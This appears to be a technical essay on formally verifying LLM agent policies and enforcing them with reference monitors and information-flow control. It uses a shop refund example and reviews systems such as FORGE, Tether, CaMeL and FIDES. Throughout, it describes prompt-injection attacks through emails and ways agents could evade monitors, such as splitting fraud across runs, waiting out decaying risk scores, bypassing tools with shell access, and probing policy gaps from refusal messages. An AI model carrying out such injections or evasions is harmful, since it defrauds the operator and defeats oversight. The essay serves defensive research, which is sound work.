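*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one planning benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, were semantically correct. The survey describes the syntactic validity of such translations as high, so a parser will accept many that mean the wrong thing. The benchmark covers plans rather than permissions, and the survey gives its lowest certainty grade to seven of its nine main claims.

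Models do much better on small programming problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems write Lean specifications for the 161 problems in the CLEVER benchmark. Over several attempts, the best system produced a defensible specification for 98.8% of them, although the validity judgements came largely from the AI systems themselves. Results were worse in a stricter test of GPT-5's specifications for Python functions, cited in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Of the specifications that accepted the correct program, only 39.5% also rejected every deliberately broken version. The others were too permissive, like the rule that allows $149 twice.

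Human translators don't seem to be reliable either. The audit by Sosso and colleagues found 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 of the 80, the mistake involved a common pitfall in writing Lean. Fifteen used "P and Q" where they needed "if P then Q". At the refund desk, that would turn "a refund above $200 needs approval" into "every refund must be above $200 and approved", and an ordinary $149 refund would fail. The audit also attributes 21 cases to misreading the English, some of which may also be among the 48.

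The three AI systems still proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed reference specifications. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications, while comparing two specifications of the same problem exposed most of them.

### What a Lean compiler checks

Rashie and Rashi (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, propose using Lean as a guardrail for financial agents. Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, translates a firm's written limits into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, a gateway executes it only if Lean can verify that the trade satisfies the translated rules. If Aristotle's code contains an error, Lean rejects it, and Aristotle tries again until the code compiles. Rashie and Rashi claim that this effectively neutralises the risk of "hallucinated compliance".

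The argument relies on Aristotle's record in mathematics, where the system is usually given a theorem and looks for a proof. If Aristotle confuses two similar concepts, the proof fails and Lean reports the error. But when Aristotle translates a policy, it writes the statement itself, and a wrong statement can still compile, as the flawed CLEVER references did.

The paper's sample policy, "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital," is ambiguous. The limit could apply to each trade or to the day's total, and Lean will compile either version. If the rule compares each trade with the capital available that morning, an agent can make ten trades of 9% each and commit 90% of the firm's capital, with a valid proof for every trade.

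Rashie and Rashi concede most of the objection. They say the output is correct only "relative to the formalized problem statement", and they call the translation layer the system's primary vulnerability. Lean can stop an agent from falsely claiming that a trade satisfies the formal rule, which is useful, but it can't check whether that rule correctly states the firm's policy. The same qualification applies to Google's claim that proven policies give auditors "clear proof of compliance".

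### Catching a mistranslation

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that people who generate policies automatically should also verify them formally, but it treats verifying that a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem. The available remedies solve only part of that problem.

The
simplest check is a coverage check, which tests whether every clause of the written policy has at least one rule. NOMOS extracted rules from only 6 of 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of 12 sections of the retail policy. Some sections may contain nothing that a monitor could enforce, so a person has to look at each gap. About half of the retail agent's remaining violations fell under two clauses with no compiled rule, one of which concerned where refunds may be sent. But *r* ≤ price(*o*) would pass a coverage check, since the clause on refund totals does have a rule.

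Another remedy is to show people concrete cases. A shop manager who doesn't know formal logic can still judge this one: "The order cost $149. We have already refunded $149. The policy allows another $149. Should it?" Such a case is hard to find because most refunds that the faulty rule allows are fine, such as $20 on an order with no earlier refunds. A manager who has approved fifty of those may not read the fifty-first carefully. And if the vocabulary has no fact for earlier refunds, the case on the screen won't show them.

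Cases are more informative when they come from a disagreement. Two people or models can formalise the same sentence separately, and a solver can then look for a refund that one version allows and the other blocks. This works only if the two make different mistakes, and Dai and colleagues show that models easily repeat the same mistake. They asked a model to specify a function that returns the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, the most common answer, with 8 votes, wrongly allowed −1 even when such a position exists. The correct answer got 5 votes, so choosing by vote would have selected the wrong specification.

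One method builds two special-purpose languages for each task and has a model write the specification in each. Both languages can express the correct specification, but their building blocks differ so much that the model can't reuse the structure of its first answer in the second. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming problems, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative. In one case, a disagreement between the two versions revealed that the task description was ambiguous.

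Agreement between two translations of a policy is evidence that they are correct, but not proof. NOMOS's compiled rules and the hand-written reference rules both prohibited cabin changes for basic economy passengers, so comparing them revealed nothing. Two translators could also both decide that the shop's limit applies to each refund separately. Sosso and colleagues found that CLEVER's equivalence test counts any two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either. They suggest requiring a working example for each specification. For the refund policy, an engineer could require at least one example of a refund that it allows and one that it blocks.

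### Checking whether a changed policy permits anything new

Once a shop has a policy it trusts, checking later changes is easier because both versions are formal. The shop can set a maximum policy, max, and ask a solver whether a proposed policy, new, allows any action *x* outside it:

∃*x*: new(*x*) ∧ ¬max(*x*).

A *containment query* checks whether a new policy allows any action that the maximum policy prohibits. If the solver proves that no such action exists, the new policy stays within the maximum. Suppose the maximum allows refunds of up to $200 without approval. If a proposal raises that limit to $500, the solver might return an unapproved refund of $201, which the new policy allows and the maximum prohibits. If the proposal lowers the limit to $100, the solver finds no such refund, and the change can go ahead without creating new permissions.

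NVIDIA offers a similar policy prover for OpenShell, its software for running agents in restricted environments. It checks whether the modelled permissions, including access that connected services contribute, stay within boundaries the operator has defined. A policy might block changes through GitHub's API but still let the agent run git, which can make changes over a different protocol. If the model of the policy leaves out that route, the solver won't find it. And if the shop uses the faulty per-refund rule as its boundary, every policy within that boundary may be just as faulty.

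### Policies written during a task

A fixed policy can't anticipate every task, so some systems let a model write or loosen the policy as the agent works. When an OpenShell agent hits a restriction, it can propose a policy update, and NVIDIA says the user has final approval. A code change proposed in May by zredlined (2026), a collaborator on the project, automates part of this. After a denied network request, the agent proposes a narrow policy change, and a prover examines what the change would add. If the prover reports no new findings, the system approves the change in about a second; otherwise, it waits for a person.

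By this point, the agent may already have read an injected email. Suppose the attacker wrote in it that a new goodwill programme allows refunds of $10,000 to a certain account, and the model treats this as true and adds it to the policy. The monitor will then enforce the attacker's rule correctly, and the proof that the refund complied with the policy will be valid.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires that an authorised user, administrator or developer establish the policy, and that outside content never expand permissions by itself. A containment query can help enforce this because its answer doesn't depend on who suggested the change or why. But it has to compare the proposed policy with a fixed maximum, not with the current policy. An agent proposes a change because the current policy denied something, so a useful change always permits something new. "No new findings"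 in OpenShell can only mean that the prover found none of the problems it looks for. An attacker can still ask for anything within those limits.

Writing the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted avoids this problem, but the policy may then lack details the task requires. Progent, for example, has a model generate a policy for each task from the user's request. When Yu and colleagues compared it with NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with NOMOS. (Progent's developers report 1.0% for generated policies in their own tests, and Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy that NOMOS compiled.) Twelve of Progent's sixteen failures came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. The generated policy couldn't specify the right account, so Progent accepted the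 attacker's account number. NOMOS's fixed rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. It blocked the attacker, but in one of the two tasks it also blocked the genuine payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

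## Checking every action outside the model

The formula for the three refund rules has no effect until a program checks every tool call against it. The tools often don't do this themselves. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in customer-service benchmarks execute any well-formed call, including calls the written policy prohibits. Compliance then depends entirely on the model, unless a monitor outside the model enforces the policy. A formal proof of compliance is usually a proof about that monitor.

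### Three requirements on a monitor

In 1972, James Anderson's planning study for the US Air Force set out three requirements for such a program, known as a *reference monitor*. Every action must go through it, nothing it controls may tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify completely.

Suppose the email with the hidden demand succeeds, and the model requests the $10,000. With a monitor in place, the following happens:

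1. The program that runs the agent passes the tool call to the monitor instead of the payment system.
2. The monitor looks up the order in the shop's database. The price is $149, and earlier refunds come to $0.
3. It tests whether 0 + 10,000 ≤ 149. This is false, so it denies the call.
4. The program tells the model that the refund would exceed the order's price, and the loop continues.

The model, still following the email, might now request a payment of $149 to the attacker's card. The monitor denies that too, because the card differs from the one in the order record. It would allow a $149 payment to the original card, no matter who suggested it.

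If the agent's program also holds the payment key, it can skip step 1. FORGE, the Datalog-based monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), partly solves this problem. It can add a credential to an outgoing web request on the server, so the agent need not hold the key. If the agent can edit the policy file, step 3 may compare the refund with a limit the attacker chose. If the monitor is too large to verify, nobody can be sure that step 3 works as documented. The refund monitor needs only a few comparisons and a database lookup. A monitor for arbitrary shell commands, such as *Tether*, has to rely on an entire operating system kernel, so it meets the third requirement only on a very loose reading.

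### Two questions to ask a solver

A monitor can use an SMT solver for step 3, but the result depends on how the query is written. Suppose a customer returns a $500 coat and the agent requests a $300 refund, which needs a person's approval. The approval service is down, so the monitor has no value for *approved*. Let *F* be the known facts together with the request, and *P* the policy.

The monitor could ask whether the action is *consistent* with the policy:

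Is *F* ∧ *P* satisfiable? If so, allow the call.

Here *F* includes *r* = 300, and *P* includes *r* > 200 → *approved*. *F* does not fix the value of *approved*, so the solver can set it to true. Both formulas then hold, the answer is yes, and the shop pays $300 that nobody approved.

Alternatively, the monitor could ask whether the facts *entail* the policy, which it does by looking for a violation:

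Is *F* ∧ ¬*P* satisfiable? If not, allow the call.

This time the solver can set *approved* to false, which breaks the policy without contradicting any known fact. The answer is yes again, which now means a violation is possible, so the monitor blocks the call.

| Approval records for the coat | Consistency check | Entailment check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Allows | Allows |
| Not approved | Blocks | Blocks |
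| No record | Allows | Blocks |
| Both "approved" and "not approved" | Blocks | Allows |

The last row shows why the entailment check isn't enough by itself. If the facts in *F* contradict each other, no situation fits them, so the solver can't find one that also breaks the policy, and the check passes. The monitor should therefore confirm that *F* is satisfiable before looking for a violation. It should also block the call if the solver runs out of time.

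If the facts assign exactly one value to every variable in the policy, the two checks give the same result. A consistency check is safe only when something else guarantees that no fact is missing.

### Solver checks on an airline's policy

The system in Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, uses the consistency check. An expert lists the variables that need values for each tool. When the agent proposes a call, a language model extracts those values from the conversation and the call's arguments. The solver then looks for values of the remaining variables that satisfy the policy. If it finds some, the call executes. Otherwise the agent receives a minimal set of conflicting constraints and can revise its plan, up to three times. (Since a language model supplies the facts, an email claiming that a manager approved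 the refund could become one of them.)

One failure that Winston and colleagues report shows the weakness of this check. An automatically translated rule allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but didn't prohibit later ones. For a passenger who booked 30 hours ago, the solver could set "cancellation allowed" to true without a contradiction, so the call went through. Winston and colleagues tightened such rules by hand. An entailment check would have blocked the call even with the loose rule, because the rule doesn't imply that a cancellation at 30 hours is allowed.

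They tested the final version on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four trials per task. With the checker, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct changes, though overall task success rose slightly. Its results were more consistent too. The rate at which it succeeded in all *k* trials fell by 26% as *k* rose from one to four, compared with 40% without the checker.

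A reduction to 29% is useful but far from a guarantee. The paper doesn't separate the remaining errors by cause, which could be incomplete rules, wrongly extracted facts or values the solver was free to choose, so it is hard to tell how much a stricter check would help.

### Missing facts in Datalog

Datalog handles missing facts differently. It treats any statement that it can't derive as false. Palumbo and colleagues give this example of a rule:

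```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

If the approval service is down, the monitor can't derive `HasApproval`, so it denies the call, which is the safe outcome for the $300 coat.

The same convention can also fail dangerously. The Datalog version of the shop's first rule denies a refund if the amount plus earlier refunds exceeds the price. If the database has no price for an order, the monitor can't derive that denial, even for a $10,000 refund. In FORGE, a denial overrides any permission, and if the rules produce neither, a default decision applies. If the default is "allow", the refund goes through. The shop can prevent this by writing a rule that permits refunds within the price and making "deny" the default, so that a missing price blocks the refund.

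Before an action takes effect, FORGE suspends it until the graph of earlier events is up to date. FORGE then gathers facts about the action, the authenticated user and everything that may have influenced the action, and evaluates the rules. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies never executes, provided that every relevant action goes through the monitor and the facts are faithful.

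In one test, five agents researched drug side effects and needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Over 15 trials, they made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. The checks were also fast, with a median decision time of 0.19 milliseconds on the server when 32 agents ran at once.

### A proof by induction

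These tests cover particular runs, while a proof has to cover all of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, offer one for agents whose every action goes through a solver. Let Φ be the safety rules and *s*ₖ the system's state after *k* steps. At the refund desk, the state would include the total refunded, *T*, and Φ would include *T* ≤ price. The proof goes by induction on *k*:

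- **Safe start.** People check that the initial state *s*₀ satisfies Φ. With no refunds yet, *T* = 0.
- **Blocked step.** Suppose *s*ₖ satisfies Φ, and the solver finds the proposed action incompatible with *s*ₖ or Φ. The monitor blocks the action, so the state stays the same and still satisfies Φ.
- **Allowed step.** Suppose *s*ₖ satisfies Φ, and the solver finds the state, the action and Φ jointly satisfiable. The action executes, and the new state satisfies Φ.

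Every reachable state therefore satisfies Φ, whatever the model requests. The proof is the standard argument for an invariant, which is a strength. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that Gödel's and Turing's theorems may provide a foundation for this kind of security, but the proof uses neither.

The allowed step needs more care because it relies on a consistency check. "Jointly satisfiable" means that at least one outcome fits the rules, but the proof requires the actual outcome to fit them. The two conditions are equivalent if the state and the action determine every value that Φ mentions. The state and the action do so in the paper's main example, a series of transfers under a daily limit, where the new total is the old total plus the amount. If the state had no value for *approved*, as with the coat, the step would fail.

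The proof also states two assumptions. The first, *structured intent fidelity*, requires the executed action to match the structured request that the solver checked, with no side effects outside the model. It doesn't require the request to match what the user wanted, so an injected request poses no special difficulty. Ordinary payment faults do. Suppose the payment system sends $149 but its confirmation gets lost, and the program tries again. The shop has now paid $298, while the monitor's state records one refund. (Payment systems commonly prevent this by giving each refund a unique key and ignoring repeats, but then the proof depends on that mechanism too.)

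The second assumption is that people write the rules and that the model can't alter them or the state variables. This is reasonable for the rules, which can sit in a read-only file. The state is harder to protect because *T* has to change after every refund, so some component needs write access to it. If staff also issue refunds by hand in another system, *T* will be too low even if no attacker has touched it.

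The shop will probably want to change its rules eventually. In the transfer example, the daily limit can differ from $500 only if the agent's privilege level is at least 10, and the agent starts at level 1. This stops the agent from raising its own limit, but the proof now depends on whatever assigns privilege levels.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried the transfer example with several models. Their check blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate sequence, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. They describe these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not statistical evidence. They acknowledge that if the rules omit a dangerous transition, an agent can make it without breaking any rule.

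### Ten refunds of $149

Suppose a customer requests a $149 refund ten times on a $149 order. A monitor that checks only the current request allows all ten, because each is within the price, goes to the right card and needs no approval. The shop pays out $1,490. In the transfer tests, a conventional access check judged each transfer separately, so it let through attacks that split a large transfer into small ones. As a result, it classified only 50% of sequences correctly with four of the five models that produced valid runs.

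The remedy is to store *T* and update it after each refund, but where *T* is stored also matters. If every email starts a new run and the monitor resets *T* to 0 each time, ten emails can still get ten refunds. The monitor would apply the correct rule every time, and a proof about any single run would be valid.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, call this *per-trajectory reset* (a trajectory is a single run). They argue that it affects most current safeguards for agents.

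Their main result is a limit on what such a monitor can detect. Suppose an attacker spreads ten fraudulent requests over ten runs, and everything the monitor observes across those runs has the same joint probability distribution as in ten honest runs. The monitor's decisions depend only on what it observes, so it must raise an alarm equally often in both cases, even with more computing power or a better model. If it catches 90% of the attacks, it also flags 90% of the honest sequences.

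A ledger kept outside the runs that shows nine earlier refunds on the same order separates the fraud from honest requests perfectly. An order record that the agent reads during the run also does this if it lists past refunds, because the fraud and the honest requests then produce different observations. Resetting the monitor is therefore harmful only when its observations in the new run don't reveal what happened before.

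One compromise is to carry a risk score from run to run and let it fade. Wu, Jia and colleagues prove that a patient attacker can simply wait for the score to drop. Suppose a suspicious request sets the score to 0.8, each quiet run multiplies it by 0.8, and the monitor relaxes its checks once the score falls below 0.1. The attacker has to wait for ten quiet runs, and this number stays the same however long the agent operates.

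Their own system, LoopHarness, stops the score from fading once any fixed rule about admission, memory integrity or authorisation has been broken. It keeps its records in a cryptographically chained log, so that an attacker who corrupts the agent's memory can't quietly reset the counters. They prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions over *N* runs is at most

*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/δ,

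where δ is the minimum chance that a checking component detects an attack, and *B* and *m* don't depend on *N*. With *B* = 5, *m* = 1 and δ = 0.5, for instance, the bound is 7, whether the agent runs for a day or a decade. The first part, *B* + *m* − 1, comes from fixed rules and holds even if a model used for checking colludes with the attacker. The last term depends on that model's ability to detect what the rules miss.

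A bound that allows seven unauthorised payments may not reassure a shop. A permanent ledger works better for the refund total, because it permits no refund above the price. Bounds that allow some violations are more useful for harm that nobody has managed to express as an exact rule.

Wu, Jia and colleagues also ran attacks that work through memory, task queues and other state that persists between runs. These succeeded 88.4% to 97.6% of the time against the other defences tested, and 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness. With no attack, LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the target tasks. The other defences weren't built to track such state, so the gap is less surprising than LoopHarness's low failure rate.

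### How *Tether* keeps state

Keeping state is harder when the agent can run shell commands, because the monitor may need to remember a property of a file. Sistla and colleagues give an example in which an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, then runs the same upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and block the second.

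*Tether* runs each command in a temporary copy of the filesystem and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". A policy engine written in Lean checks these against its current state, which consists of a sensitivity label for each resource, a label for what the agent has read, and the agent's privilege level. If the engine allows every action, *Tether* keeps the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both. In the example, the copy changes the report's label from public to sensitive, so the engine blocks the second upload.

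Sistla and colleagues prove several properties of the engine in Lean, including that a denied action leaves the security state unchanged, which the "blocked step" of the induction requires. They also prove that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision and that nothing can bypass a policy marked as required. They have no such proof for their translation from system calls to actions, which they instead tested with large numbers of generated inputs.

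*Tether* then applied one policy to two benchmarks for coding agents, with 344 recorded attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones. It blocked every attack within its scope, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of in-scope harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Some of these false alarms occur because *Tether* assumes that when a script reads one file and then writes another, data moved between them, even if it didn't.

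This kind of state wouldn't stop the ten refunds. In *Tether*'s rules, sending data to a network address leaves the security state unchanged, so the engine would treat the tenth refund like the first. Lean can express a running total, but someone would have to add a refund action that updates one.

### A proof with every call

In all of these systems, the monitor itself determines whether to allow an action. *Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997, gives the harder part of that work to the party requesting permission. The supplier of a program must prove it safe, and the recipient only checks the proof. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is difficult, so the recipient needs to trust only a small checker.

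*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to each tool call. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the tools listed in a formal contract. Each call must come with a Lean proof that the contract's conditions will hold throughout the operation, regardless of what the outside world returns or what the agent can't see. If the proof fails, nothing executes, and the agent gets an error message it can use to try again.

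The proof must cover every case that the model of the tools allows. Suppose a contract limits spending to €2,000, and the agent has already committed €1,850. If a payment can attract a fee of up to €15, the agent can't prove that a €140 payment is safe, because the total might reach €2,005. It can prove that a €130 payment is safe. Likewise, it couldn't prove that the $300 refund for the coat complies with the shop's policy while the approval status is unknown. This is the same test as the entailment check, but here the agent has to supply the proof.

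A hijacked agent might attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. Wu, Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to proof-carrying code, that a model's proof may not match what executes. They derive the constraints from the action instead of trusting the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues deal with the problem by having the Airlock write the statement to be proved, using the contract, the tool models and what the agent can see. The agent supplies only the proof. In their travel-booking example, an injected email tells the agent to send a passport to an unapproved address. The agent tries, but the statement it would need to prove is false.

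They prove that the contract's conditions hold for every agent, including a malicious one, and they formalise the construction in Lean. The result still depends on the tool models being accurate and the Airlock's software being sound. The shop doesn't need this method for its three refund rules, since a monitor can decide each of them with simple arithmetic. The method is more useful when a condition is too complex for the monitor to decide alone but an agent can still find a proof for particular actions.

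Incomplete conditions also limit the usefulness of a checked proof. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested Lean-checked conditions before and after each action in a small filesystem sandbox. The system blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of prohibited text patterns, and didn't block any legitimate deletions or similar changes. But it missed the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. The remaining attacks got through because the conditions didn't cover them, and the system's logs showed which clauses were missing.

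### Verifying the plan first

A monitor that judges one action at a time may notice a problem too late. An agent could cancel a customer's order and only then discover that it can't issue the refund. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the agent write a plan before calling any tool, in a small language of steps, branches and conditions. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks three things:

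- Every tool call meets the tool's requirements. If Σ describes what is known at that step, *g* is the condition for taking the branch, and *P* is the tool's requirement, Dafny must prove Σ ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*. This is an entailment check.
- The plan can't get stuck. Each step must be reachable, and at least one branch out of it must always be available. The reachability check also rules out contradictory facts, the case in which an entailment check fails.
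- Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

In their example, an airline prohibits cancellations once any flight on the booking has taken off. A model writes a plan that checks the booking's age but not its flight status. Dafny rejects the plan before the agent changes the booking, and the model receives an explanation and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, the system proceeds with the best partly verified plan.

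The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor also checks each call against the policy and the history of the run. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for another permitted route.

Every run obeyed the formal specifications across 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models, while the best of the other methods reached 93% conformance. A perfect score is roughly what one should expect from a monitor that blocks any call that would break those specifications, so the task success rates are more informative. He and colleagues report that these were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark, or 1.7 times as high on average.

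### Routes around the monitor

None of these guarantees covers an action that never reaches the monitor. If the refund agent has shell access and can read the payment key, it can send $10,000 with a one-line command instead of calling the refund tool. Filtering commands by their text doesn't reliably prevent this, because a harmless-looking command can start a script that contacts the payment system.

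*Tether* addresses this by observing what a command does instead of trying to predict it from the text. It can't follow data in detail through a database or a background service, though Sistla and colleagues say it can detect such interactions and block them at the boundary. FORGE intercepts tool calls and requests made through particular web libraries, but a program can bypass both kinds of interception by opening its own network connection.

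A refund desk has a much simpler solution. The shop can deny the agent shell access and keep the payment key in the gateway, which uses it only for approved refunds. This wouldn't work for an agent that writes software.

The monitor may also miss the agent's final reply. In FORGE's tests on AgentDojo, the attacks that still had an effect worked through that reply, which FORGE didn't check. A monitor that examines only refund calls would stop a $10,000 payment but not an email promising the customer that money.

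### What blocking costs

A low attack success rate means little unless we also know how many tasks the agent completed. Palumbo and colleagues report both for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Each configuration below also repeats the user's original request after every batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Protection added | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
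|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model chooses which tools to allow | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential actions after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checking the origin of each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two FORGE policies offer almost the same protection, but one allows nearly twice as many tasks. The choice of policy therefore matters far more here than the choice of monitor. Even under the better policy, with no attack, the agent fails about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

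Results on τ²-bench are more encouraging. FORGE raised average task success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to refuse a request, so blocking a prohibited change can turn a failure into a success. The gains came mainly from cases where FORGE blocked an action. Among the 33 combinations of airline task and model with at least one blocked action, success rose by 31.1 percentage points.

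FORGE tells the agent why it blocked an action, which lets the agent correct itself. A hijacked agent gets the same explanations. In a 12-round test by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a model trying to leak confidential data used the refusals to work out which network it had to be on, and by the sixth round it had legitimately read the database. A rule against going online after reading confidential data then stopped it from sending anything out. If the policy had lacked that rule, the explanations would have helped the model find the gap.

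## Limiting what injected text can cause

The shop's formula permits any refund up to the order's price. Suppose a $149 lamp arrives with a scratched base, and the returns desk records an allowance of $30. The customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund the full $149, and the agent requests that amount. The monitor allows it because the total doesn't exceed the price, the card is right and the amount is too small to need approval. To stop this refund, the shop needs a rule about where the number came from. *Information-flow control* supplies such rules. It labels data by origin and secrecy, and restricts where labelled data may go and what it may influence.

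### How labels combine

In the simplest scheme, every value has a trust label, T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a secrecy label, L (public) or H (secret). A value computed from several others takes the more restrictive label of each kind. With ⊔ for "combined with",

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

If the agent writes a note that draws on both the customer's private fraud score and the customer's email, the note is secret and untrusted.

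Labels can also name people, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). A secrecy label can list everyone who may read a document. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. A trust label can list everyone who might have written the data, and when two documents are combined, the new label includes everyone on either list.

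For the lamp, the email has the label U and the allowance in the order record has the label T. The shop adds a rule that the amount of a refund must be trusted. If the $149 comes from the email, it brings the label U with it, and the monitor blocks the call. The $30 from the record passes. (This assumes that outsiders can't write to the record.)

In an ordinary program we can see which variable an amount came from, but in a language model any token in the context may affect any token of the output. A cautious system therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the model reads one email, every tool call is treated as untrusted, and the rule blocks the legitimate $30 along with the $149. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem taint explosion. The two best-known systems in this area, CaMeL and FIDES, try to avoid it by keeping the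 email away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

### CaMeL fixes the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe the design, which works roughly like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, and nothing untrusted, and writes a program of tool calls.
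2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value by its source.
3. When the program needs something from an email, a *quarantined* model reads the email and returns a value. It can't call tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

Suppose the shop's ticket system asks the agent to handle the claim on order 5512. The program might be:

```
order   = look_up(5512)
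email   = read_claim(5512)
damaged = quarantined_model("Is damage reported?", email)
if damaged: refund(order, order.allowance, order.card)
```

Hidden text in the email can make the quarantined model answer "yes" about an undamaged lamp. It can't change the amount or the card, or add another payment, because the program was written before the email arrived.

### FIDES checks labels at each call

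A fixed program is awkward when the next step depends on what the last one found. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop and hides data from the model instead. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. The main model can also read the variable's contents, but from then on its context has the variable's label.

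FIDES then checks each call before executing it. A policy can apply either or both of two rules. The first requires that both the choice of tool and its arguments be trusted if the call is consequential. The second allows a call to send data out only if everyone who can read the channel is entitled to read the data. This second rule limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent it, because a hijacked agent can still send a document to people who could already see it. A policy can also require only some arguments to be trusted, such as the recipient of a message, while letting the message's text depend on a web search.

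The refund agent still has to learn from the email whether the lamp is damaged. For such cases, Costa and colleagues let the separate model answer only "yes" or "no". A policy may accept that answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because an attacker controls just one bit. The attacker could use it to get an undeserved $30 refund, but not to change the amount to $10,000. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their tests because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

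### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and compared it with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into its context. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Label checks | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
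| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Both agents still complete far fewer tasks than one with no protection. Some of these failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

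The zeros need two qualifications. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 20 successful attacks against the basic agent with checks and 3 against FIDES. Costa and colleagues read these cases and discounted them because the policy had blocked the call or permitted the action, or because the attack had changed only some text. They also labelled a data field untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack through it. A shop doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right.

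Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of runs with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. A second model showed a similar drop. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs with the checks off and none of 588 with them on. Fixing the program in advance therefore provided nearly all the protection against these attacks, while the policy checks cut task completion by almost half. The checks would matter more against an attacker who targets the quarantined model's answers.

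The results look much worse in another set of reruns, reported in *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On AgentDojo's worst category of attack, CaMeL let through 0.3%, 28% or 36% of attacks, depending on the model. On a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, CaMeL completed at most 3.75% of tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, 24% to 40% of attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 5% to 19% against an agent with no defence.

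These results are hard to interpret. Blocking consequential calls after untrusted input shouldn't make an agent easier to hijack, so the WASP figures may reflect how the labels and policies were adapted to web tasks more than the method itself. Li and colleagues were also testing a rival defence, and they report the worst attack category, whereas Garby and colleagues pool all attacks. Still, how well CaMeL and FIDES work clearly depends a lot on the model, the tasks and who sets them up.

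### Comparing two runs

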